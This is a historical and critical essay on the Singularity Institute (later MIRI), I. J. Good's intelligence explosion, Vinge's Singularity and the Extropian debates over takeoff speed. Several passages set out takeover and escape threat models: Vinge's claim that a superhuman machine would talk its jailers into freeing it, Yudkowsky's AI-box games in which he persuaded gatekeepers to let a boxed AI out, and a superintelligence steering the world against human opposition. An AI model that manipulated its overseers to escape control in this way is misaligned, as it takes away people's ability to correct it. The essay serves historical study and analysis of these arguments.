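# The Singularity Institute, its critics and the intelligence explosion in early AI futurism

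## From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on how to create a self-improving artificial intelligence, and later mostly on how to keep one from harming people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with two backers. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its members held that intelligence is the main source of human power over the world, and that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at making further improvements, a process they called recursive self-improvement. Such a machine might pass quickly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the whole range of human intellectual work, to superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

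Economists, AI developers and fellow futurists disputed almost every part of this, and several of them knew Yudkowsky from the same mailing lists. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War.

### Good's argument

Good presented the idea of an intelligence explosion to an audience at IBM at the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

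1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

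The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage tend to leave out the proviso. The proviso is odd because Good assumed that the builders would have to ask the machine how to control it.

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does, but this does not guarantee that it can design a machine better than *itself*, or much better, or soon. Good assumes all of this with the word "unquestionably" in step 4, and most of the later dispute is about those assumptions. Good (1962) had already remarked that the process could stall if a selfish machine did not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one.

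Step 1 requires an ultraintelligent machine, and a machine that merely equals a person does not meet the definition. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine equal to a person, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied, in a passage Barrat reprints, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess about the cost of intelligence, and Good's argument depends on something like it being true.

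Good opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought that people needed better thinking than their own to get through the Cold War. In the 1959 lecture, though, he had allowed for either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and had said that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that he wrote for an award ceremony and that nobody read aloud, he suspected that "survival" in that sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat got the note from Good's former assistant.

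Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", a forecast that looks better now than it probably did during the decades when most AI researchers had given up on neural networks.

### Vinge's Singularity

The word "Singularity" came into general use through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) traced his own use of the idea to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. The idea spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium that gave the name to the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge knew that the mathematician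 John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress accelerating, while he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity.

Good had imagined a machine that engineers build on purpose. Vinge allowed for four routes: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. He tended to favour the routes that start from people, which he called intelligence amplification. He reasoned that building on the human brain, where evolution has already solved the hardest problems, should be easier than first working out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that.

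Vinge also predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is a weak basis, since he said himself that the software would probably be a tricky business with many false starts. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in all areas, though 2030 has not yet passed. To his credit, he described what failure would look like. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work behind it, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

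The prediction of rapid change rested on an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. By analogy, a mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and it might throw away all the old rules "in the blink of an eye". The analogy makes a large jump plausible but doesn't show how fast it would happen.

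Vinge's readers best remembered his claim that prediction had a limit. He said that writers of hard science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He still made some predictions himself, including that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would, over some years of its own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. For the same reason, he thought that governments could not prevent such machines by passing laws.

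### Extropians, Singularitarians and SL4

The Extropians were one circle that took all this seriously. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and ability well past their present limits. According to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (Goertzel, 2010), the philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s, and organised five "Extro" conferences. The circle grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. According to *The Subculture*, they had their own handshake, and some came to their events dressed as space colonists.

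About 2,000 people wrote some 130,000 messages to the extropians' mailing list over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. They discussed Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, politics and AI. The same page lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky among the notable members, but it copies the names from Wikipedia, so they would need checking against the archive. In 1998 some extropians argued at length over whether Vinge's sudden Singularity was plausible.

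Outsiders often took the Extropians for a political sect, and some insiders briefly did too. In 1997 Bostrom told the list that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state entirely. More objected, and Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, withdrew the description and apologised. More (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, wrote that the movement's principles set out shared attitudes and values and had never included even libertarianism. That may be right about the principles, but two years later Yudkowsky still counted "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the list's favourite topics.

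He said so in the course of leaving, or half leaving. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". The Extropians, he reported, had three repeated complaints about their own list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts. The new list was to fix this by being small and practical. He would approve every member. He wanted "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and he was frank about the exchange rate. Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he would relax the standards far enough to let in "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested. (Some chronologies put the launch on 11 March 1999, and so does the charter itself. But the announcement is dated 5 April and sets the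 opening for 11 April, which was a Sunday, as the charter requires. March is a slip.)

The charter also barred members from discussing whether a future is desirable in principle, and from discussing philosophy, ethics or morality beyond brief citations. Members could return to the Extropians to discuss these subjects. Within a few years, the man who wrote the rule was writing almost entirely about what a superintelligence ought to value.

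The third list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), started in February 2000. Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about future technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and SL4 was for those who could start at the highest level. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls wild ideas of all sorts, chiefly AGI, and a standing argument about whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. He remembers Drexler, Hanson, More, the AI developer Ben Goertzel, the cryptographer Hal Finney and the nanotechnology advocate Christine Peterson, though he is no longer sure who was on which list.

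### The Institute, 2000 to 2013

On the first day of 2000, Yudkowsky published a document called "The Plan to Singularity" and posted it to the lists. In May he rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for what he called a seed AI, one built to understand and rewrite its own design. On 27 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Institute with his backers Brian and Sabine Atkins.

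The record shows a less clear-cut shift from hurrying the Singularity to making it safe than the usual story, which places a clean break some time after the Institute's founding. The Singularitarian charter of 1999 is all about speed. Yet on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the Institute's name for an AI whose goals are designed to stay good for people as it grows more capable. The Institute therefore used the word "Friendly" early, perhaps from the start, and the SL4 member remembers Yudkowsky pressing the subject from about the time that list began.

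Yudkowsky's view of how hard the problem was seems to have changed more slowly. The wiki places his "naturalistic awakening", his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, somewhere between 2000 and 2003. If a sufficiently intelligent mind works out what is right and then does it, the fastest route to superintelligence is also the best one, and a rule against discussing ethics merely saves time. But if it does not, hurrying is about the worst thing one can do until somebody knows how to specify the goals. In September 2000 Yudkowsky declared large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete, and in June 2001 the Institute published version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI", its first long treatment of the goals problem. It still tried to build things, and in July 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003.

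Yudkowsky also took up Vinge's point about locked-up machines in a series of role-playing games. He played an AI in a box and tried to talk another person, who played the gatekeeper, into letting him out. According to the wiki, he won the first three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005. Three games with volunteers from his own circle prove little about superintelligence, but they do count against the claim that no person could ever be persuaded to let the AI out.

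The Institute spent the next few years mostly looking for people. In April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the investor Peter Thiel became its best-known donor. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference for AI researchers, futurists and anyone else interested.

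The rationality book turned into a very large number of blog posts. Yudkowsky wrote them from 2006, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then on LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. According to the SL4 member, many people on the lists believed by then that AGI would be dangerous, but hardly any of them could help, because they "just didn't know how to think very good". Teaching people to reason was meant to produce researchers who could help, and it also produced a community much larger than the Institute.

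Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, moved the Institute towards mathematical research and away from public events. It sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. It changed its name early in 2013, although Timelines Wiki dates both the sale and the renaming to 2012. The new name appears on the title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a collection of their earlier blog arguments.

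### Which Singularity?

One reason to drop the word "Singularity" was that it had come to mean too many things. Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The first is accelerating change. Technological advances speed up later ones, so people should expect more change than they have seen in their own lives, although they tend to expect about the same amount. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. This is Kurzweil's Singularity. The second is Vinge's event horizon, or prediction horizon. Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move would require playing as well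 as Deep Blue. This form looks too strong, since one can still bet on Deep Blue to win. The third is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict, and is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken it over.

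The Singularity Institute defended the third meaning, and Yudkowsky listed himself and Good as its advocates. In an account of what it was and was not about, the Institute said that it did not know when the intelligence explosion would come. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, and that Moore's Law, the steady growth in transistors per chip, would not solve it. So even a good objection to Kurzweil's curves does not refute the Institute's thesis, and the curves do not support it either.

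In the strong form of the thesis, each self-improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average, *k*, is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, improvements in all, counting the first, before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last and growth continues until it meets some physical limit. A small difference in *k* can separate a useful boost from an explosion, and no one in 2007 could measure *k*. The speed also depends on how long each round takes, and a round that must wait for a new chip factory takes years.

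"Takeoff" refers to the speed and shape of an intelligence explosion. A hard takeoff is a rise from human-level to far superhuman AI within hours to months, and a soft takeoff is the same rise over years to decades. In a local takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Hanson also called "foom", a single project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than many projects growing together. Speed and locality are separate questions. A whole industry could take off in a few months through trade and copying, and one company could pull away from everyone else over twenty years. Good's argument settles neither question. He gave no speed, and in 1962 he had supposed that the machines would communicate so closely that it would be a matter of definition "whether we had one machine or several".

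## The Institute's case for the importance of intelligence

Good's argument, if it works, leads only to a very clever machine. The Institute needed a further premise, that intelligence gives power over the world. Without it, someone could accept every step of Good's argument and still not worry, because a very clever machine might be only about as powerful as a very clever professor. Yudkowsky thought that people often accepted or rejected this premise within half a second of hearing the word "intelligence", and in much of his writing he tried to change what they pictured when they heard it.

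### A weak animal with a large brain

In *The Power of Intelligence*, a short essay from before the Institute took the name MIRI, Yudkowsky describes the ancestors of humans as an observer might have seen them five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species had a weapon that beat every defence. The human ancestors had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. The observer would have had seemingly excellent reasons to call them harmless. Cutting stone takes steel, there was no steel on the savanna, and no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. Changing DNA would have seemed even less possible, since fingers are far too big to grip it.

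Their descendants do all of these things. The observer considered only what the animal could do with its body and missed the indirect routes it could find, such as using fire to melt metal and metal tools to make finer tools. Yudkowsky asks why anyone still believes that an AI can do nothing interesting over the Internet until a programmer builds it a robot body. His argument answers that one objection well.

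His answers to other objections are more uneven. He writes that when people hear "intelligence", they think of book learning and picture a socially inept chess grandmaster. So they object that success also takes charisma, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have no money. He answers that all of these depend on brains, since the brain produces charisma, people invented guns, and money exists only because people go on believing in it.

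The point about charisma works, since it only requires using the word "intelligence" broadly. The point about guns is weaker. Human minds invented guns, but the person holding one usually had nothing to do with inventing it and could use it to kill the inventor. The example supports a claim about the long run, that a species able to invent weapons ends up better armed than one that has to grow them. Humans took most of five million years to do this. An AI would be dangerous in the way the Institute feared only if it could make such gains quickly, and to argue that it could, Yudkowsky relies on Vinge's analogy with the slowness of evolution. He makes fun of an observer who is certain that the savanna apes will not fly across continents for at least another ten million years.

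Yudkowsky also argued that the idea sounds wrong because people cannot imagine a single trick that does so many jobs. They can believe in a voyage to Mars, but not in one invention that promises Mars, a cure for cancer, a cure for ageing and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He replied that one trick, intelligence, had already cured smallpox, built aeroplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire.

### The chimpanzee comparison

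Yudkowsky (2006) made the case more carefully in a chapter he drafted for a book on global catastrophic risks. He argued that because people compare themselves with other people, the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein when they should be thinking of humans. Psychologists' standard measure of the differences between people is Spearman's *g*, which captures what a person's scores on different mental tests have in common. Yudkowsky accepted that *g* correlates with real outcomes such as lifetime income. But he thought it measured "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", and that the giants' height was what needed explaining.

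Yudkowsky argued that differences in intelligence between humans are small compared with those between humans and other animals. The stock example of how little intelligence matters, a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, compares only humans and leaves out animals such as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky listed other things that help people succeed, including enthusiasm, social skills, education and musical talent, and observed that all of them are cognitive and that mice have achieved nothing in any of them. He concluded that the entire range from the village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". Replacing Einstein with a great politician such as Bismarck does not change the argument, because both fall within that dot.

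The Institute compared humans with chimpanzees to show that a modest biological change can have an enormous effect. The two species had a common ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains have the same main parts, and the human brain is roughly three times as large. Yet humans have built cities and rockets, and the survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans do with their forests. This would be surprising if gains in intelligence always brought diminishing returns. The Institute inferred that another modest improvement might matter as much as the last one did. It also follows that an AI at the level of a dull person may have very little further to go to reach Einstein's, so people who measure progress by the distance between the two will see its continued improvement as a sudden leap.

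The Institute's case depends on human intelligence not already being near the top of the scale. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that it is probably nearer the bottom, at least among minds that can build a civilisation. They called humans "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization." They reasoned that once a species becomes just clever enough to build a civilisation, it does so too soon, by evolution's standards, to have become much cleverer. They compared humans to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was a poor copier and mattered because it came first. The argument makes it likely that greater intelligence than ours is possible, but it doesn't show how much greater or how hard it would be to reach.

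The comparison has other weaknesses. It is a single case, and it compares one species with another, while the Institute's conclusion is about one machine and the whole human race. The timing is also a problem. In *Why the Fuss About Intelligence?*, a popular version for the magazine *GOOD*, Anissimov and Mijic pointed out that no chimpanzee has won a Nobel Prize in physics, and described the Singularity as a leap like the one from wild animals to human societies, but starting from humans. They dated "the rapid rise of humans" to 12,000 years ago, about when farming began, but human brains had reached their modern size long before. The change was probably not in the brain, and critics of the Institute have credited culture.

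### Intelligence as optimisation

So far "intelligence" has meant whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, which doesn't help anyone who wants to build it. The AI researcher Shane Legg had collected 71 definitions, and Yudkowsky sorted them by source in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* He complained that the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists were black boxes with human parts inside. He preferred the 18 from AI researchers, such as Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

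Yudkowsky's own definition came out of a science-fiction story that he never finished. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the plot needed a device that physically forced a particular outcome, along with whatever earlier events would lead to it. The device had no mind and had not evolved. Until then he had thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, but the device resembled both. He called all three optimisation processes, each of which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

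He preferred to describe a machine as a process that squeezes the future into one region, rather than as something with goals. When people hear that a machine has goals, they start to wonder whether it will judge some of those goals unwise, or realise that its programmers meant something else. Describing it as a process gives them no reason to hope for this. The process pushes towards that region whatever its makers had in mind, unless they built their intentions into it.

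Yudkowsky measured the squeezing in bits. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one that it actually brings about. Then

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes).

If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has halved the possibilities ten times, which makes ten bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

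An agent can gain optimisation power simply by using vast resources. Natural selection produced the eye and the brain, but it needed billions of years and an immense number of deaths. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of October 2008, Yudkowsky therefore measured intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources the agent needs, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making it. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which played chess very well but could do nothing else.

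One attraction of this definition is that it applies to a machine without anyone having to decide whether the machine really thinks. But it also makes the Institute's premise nearly true by definition. If intelligence just is the ability to get the world into the states one prefers, then of course more of it brings more power. The factual question moves somewhere else: is there a single ability that engineers can increase in a machine, and that then pays off in physics, persuasion and war alike? No definition can settle that. (The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.)

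The division by resources caused trouble as well. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, used the definition in a paper they were writing for an academic volume. A reader of Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* noticed that if all resources count, an AI can never become more intelligent by adding hardware, which was supposed to be its greatest advantage over people. Bacteria might even count as more intelligent than humans, since they achieve little but use almost nothing. The same reader proposed comparing agents that have the same actions open to them. A rich person can solve a puzzle by bribing whoever is running the test, but that doesn't make him more intelligent.

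Another reader doubted that anyone could draw the line. He asked whether a person's hands are an outside resource, since it is much harder to make notes or type a program without them. He imagined a fair contest in which an AI gets a human body and a silicon brain that runs on blood sugar, uses about twenty watts and has no network connection. But he saw that the result would be useless for prediction, because real computers have network connections and can draw more power. Another suggestion was to put two agents with incompatible goals into one world and see whose goal comes about. But A might beat B and B beat C while C beats A, in which case no single score could rank all three.

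In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) kept the definition and admitted that it was imprecise. That seems reasonable, since people worked with heat long before they could say exactly what it was. But the imprecision meant that nobody could use the formula to check whether a real machine was approaching an intelligence explosion.

### Seed AI and the advantages of a digital mind

People can do little to raise their own intelligence. They can study, sleep well and drink coffee, but they cannot rewrite the part of the brain that does the reasoning. A seed AI could rewrite its own reasoning, at least in principle. Even if it did not start out brilliant, it could begin once it understood its own design well enough to make one change that left it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky called such a change a "supporting increment", meaning progress that supports further progress, in the Extropian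 list debate with main posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that an AI only as capable as a person would still have several advantages. Its owners, or the AI itself, could add computing hardware, whereas the skull limits the size of a human brain. Signals also move much faster through a computer than along nerves. Anyone with spare machines could copy the software in minutes, while raising and training a new human researcher takes twenty-odd years. The copies would have the same goals, so they would not waste effort competing with each other. An AI could also experiment on its own code.

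Software can be sped up and copied, and these facts support much of the argument even without self-improvement. (Yudkowsky's doubling argument of 1996, in which machines design faster machines at ever shorter intervals, used speed alone, and he called it pessimistic for that reason.) But readers of Muehlhauser's draft saw limits to both advantages. One could see no benefit to quick signals beyond faster reactions. The same reader doubted that copies would make a great research team, because they would all dismiss the same ideas, so "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". Somebody would also have to divide up the work, since identical researchers are more likely than different ones to follow up the same reference.

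A more sympathetic reader thought the list was too short. An AI could save snapshots of itself and, after a mistake, replay exactly what it had been thinking. It could also run two slightly different versions of itself on the same problem from the same starting point and keep the better one, an experiment no psychologist can run on a person.

A seed AI's most important advantage is access to its own code. This is also the advantage most open to doubt, because an AI that can change its code may not know what to change. A surgeon with a perfect map of a patient's neurons would still not know which ones to move to make the patient better at algebra. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that a self-modifying AI might need to make a million changes to its code in a row without a single catastrophic one. They hoped that programmers could give strong guarantees about its motives, because computer chips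 are almost perfectly deterministic. They were assuming that the AI would be a program that someone wrote and that a good enough programmer could read. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky had compared the early faith in neural networks to alchemy. But the systems that later came closest to AGI were large neural networks, whose "code" is mostly a vast table of numbers that nobody can read like a written program.

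Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that a seed AI would make the easiest improvements first, so each new one might take more effort than the last. They still expected it to improve quickly, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. Yudkowsky returned to the question of how fast an AI would improve in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

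### Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument in steps

The paper grew out of an earlier sketch by Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, and came out in 2012 as *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims, about the arrival of human-level AI, about what would follow it, and about what was at stake. With the intermediate steps written in, the argument runs roughly like this:

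1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. Such an AI would have the advantages of a digital mind, including speed, copying, extra hardware and access to its own code.
3. It could therefore do AI research better than people can, and it would have a reason to, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.
4. So there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow.
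5. **A vastly superhuman AI could steer the world towards whatever it prefers, even if people opposed it.**
6. So everything depends on what it prefers. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy all that people value, and a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

The claim about the importance of intelligence is in step 5. Step 3 also involves intelligence, which it says produces more intelligence, but one can accept either step and deny the other. A machine might redesign itself into the best mathematician in history and still be unable to win a local election, and a machine that had never improved itself might be very good at taking control.

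Step 5 also requires a more capable machine than Good described. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses any single person, however clever. Salamon and Bostrom wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The gap between these is large because people pool their abilities, and a machine that could outthink each of them might still lose to a few billion of them with armies and a head start. The Institute expected the explosion to close that gap. Step 5 therefore depends on a large explosion in step 4, and one that stopped somewhat above the best humans would not be enough.

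The readers of Muehlhauser's draft mostly criticized other steps. One, who had never read an article about AI, could not see how the paper got from its discussion of obstacles and accelerators to "a significant probability" of AI this century, and another wanted an actual probability distribution. A third thought that the discussion of an AI's basic drives, which supports step 3, was "building a lot of speculation on little evidence". On step 6, a reader disputed the suggestion that people get only one chance to build AI safely. He pointed out that they had already failed a million times and were still here, but could not survive one *terminal* failure.

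Another reader rejected the whole framing, arguing that the intelligence explosion had been under way for thousands of years. He compared it to a nuclear explosion, which begins at critical mass and not when the bomb casing shatters. If he was right, there is a long record of how the process behaves, and the Institute had little excuse for treating it as unprecedented.

### What Yudkowsky kept and what he gave up

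Yudkowsky's early faith in intelligence went well beyond step 5. On 18 September 1998, still in his teens, he posted a parody of the Singularity debate in the style of the King James Bible, collected among the posts by Finney and colleagues. In it, each man sees the Singularity "after the profession of he who saw it". Drexler, a nanotechnologist, sees complete control over matter. Hanson, an economist, sees rapid but knowable growth, much like other revolutions. Yudkowsky casts himself as a "cognitive engineer" who declares, "Surely intelligence is the source of all potency and power". Because this character loves intelligence, he exalts the Singularity above all else. Yudkowsky adds that many of the debaters had an amateur's grasp of the others' fields, and that each trusted his own field most.

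The joke shows that Yudkowsky could already see how his own tastes had shaped his view. He didn't draw any conclusion from this until ten years later, in a series of autobiographical posts that now form the sequence *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

*My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes where Yudkowsky's love of intelligence came from. His parents told him that experience mattered more than intelligence whenever they were doing something he thought ill-advised, and also the one time he tried to argue with them about religion. He decided that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. He did not realise until his twenties that, at eleven, he could not have been more intelligent than his parents. In his view, they had plenty of intelligence but had used it "only to defeat itself". This is awkward for a crude version of his thesis, because his parents were more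 intelligent than he was but held what he regards as worse beliefs. The optimisation definition avoids this problem by judging intelligence by its results, but it then cannot rely on test scores or whatever else people usually have in mind when they call someone intelligent.

In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity and knew at once that he would spend his life creating it. He later called what followed a happy death spiral, in which admiring a thing makes each further flattering claim about it easier to believe, and each claim adds to the admiration. For example, he became sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. In the comments he agreed that intelligence had been a "terminal value" for his younger self, something good in its own right.

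Yudkowsky's worst mistake was about morality. When people asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be good, he took the question for more of his parents' talk about wisdom. He reasoned that ethics plainly takes intelligence, since a chimpanzee can't understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a superintelligence would surely be supermoral. The most popular comment under the post imagines a cow thinking this as a bolt plunges into its brain. Yudkowsky replied that bad surface analogies like this one were what had led him to dismiss the objection in the first place. Another reader defended the analogy, arguing that humans are far more intelligent than cattle, but cattle have not benefited from this because more than one set of preferences is possible.

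Yudkowsky had by then reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. Once he thought of a mind as an optimisation process, he could see that its preferences were a separate part, and that the same machinery with different preferences would steer the future somewhere else. He decided that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species for nothing. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". In 2001 he had still recommended Friendly AI only as a precaution.

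Yudkowsky placed this awakening after a paper he was writing in 2002, but warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or the year. A reader who had followed his work at the time thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier. Another reader, posting as Roko, accepted the naturalism but objected to the enthusiasm. He argued that many minds, including his own, are not optimisers in Yudkowsky's sense, and said he had seen no evidence that a mind that rewrites itself tends to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not optimisers of this kind, but stood by his insight.

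So he stopped believing that intelligence is good in itself or makes its owner good, and he gave up much of the mystery surrounding it. A superintelligence may travel faster than light if physics permits it, he now wrote, "and if not, then not". He still believed that intelligence is powerful, and in the postscript to *My Childhood Death Spiral* he calls it "the lever that lifts worlds". Once he no longer expected a superintelligence to be good, that power became a reason for alarm rather than hurry. His belief in it dates from the same years and the same mood as the beliefs he gave up, which does not make it false. But the 2008 posts offer no new evidence for it, so a reader looking for evidence has to return to the earlier argument about apes on the savanna.

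## The 1998 Extropian debate: Hanson and More against a sudden Singularity

By 1998 Vinge's readers had been talking about the Singularity for years, but Robin Hanson, an economist who was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that hardly any of them had examined it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he blames this on conversations that ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment in writing on Vinge's idea. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Hal Varian were invited but sent nothing. Thirteen people did comment, including Max More, Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky, two or three science-fiction writers and Hanson himself.

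Vinge answered the comments, and on 6 September the Extropian list opened a two-week discussion. In his announcement, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998), Hanson passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make his replies slow or brief.

Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he supposed most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of technological progress would lead to superhuman AI and a world we could hardly imagine. Vinge expected the AI within a few decades and the strange new world a few years after that. Vinge allowed that the transition might be slower, and Hanson thought this showed he was reasonable but didn't support the claim that it would be fast.

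### Hanson's objections

Vinge expected a fast transition because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking, and he raised two problems with it in the posts by Finney and colleagues. Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. Computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

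Hal Finney replied that many things affect progress, and that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking for their effect to be noticeable. This seems fair, since no computer in 1998 did research on its own, and past progress could not show what would happen when one did. But Hanson was asking for a reason to expect an explosion, and the lack of evidence about such computers does not provide that reason.

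Finney then tried to give a reason. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, it would overtake the combined power of all human brains within a few decades and eventually exceed it a millionfold, and problem-solving might grow with it. Hanson answered that even then the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. The world economy at the time took about twenty years to double, so Hanson was considering growth about ten times as fast.

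In his written comment, Hanson said he thought people pictured a self-improving machine as an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. Each success lets the engineer do the next job a little faster, and if the job never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first improvement takes a month, the whole infinite series takes 101 months.

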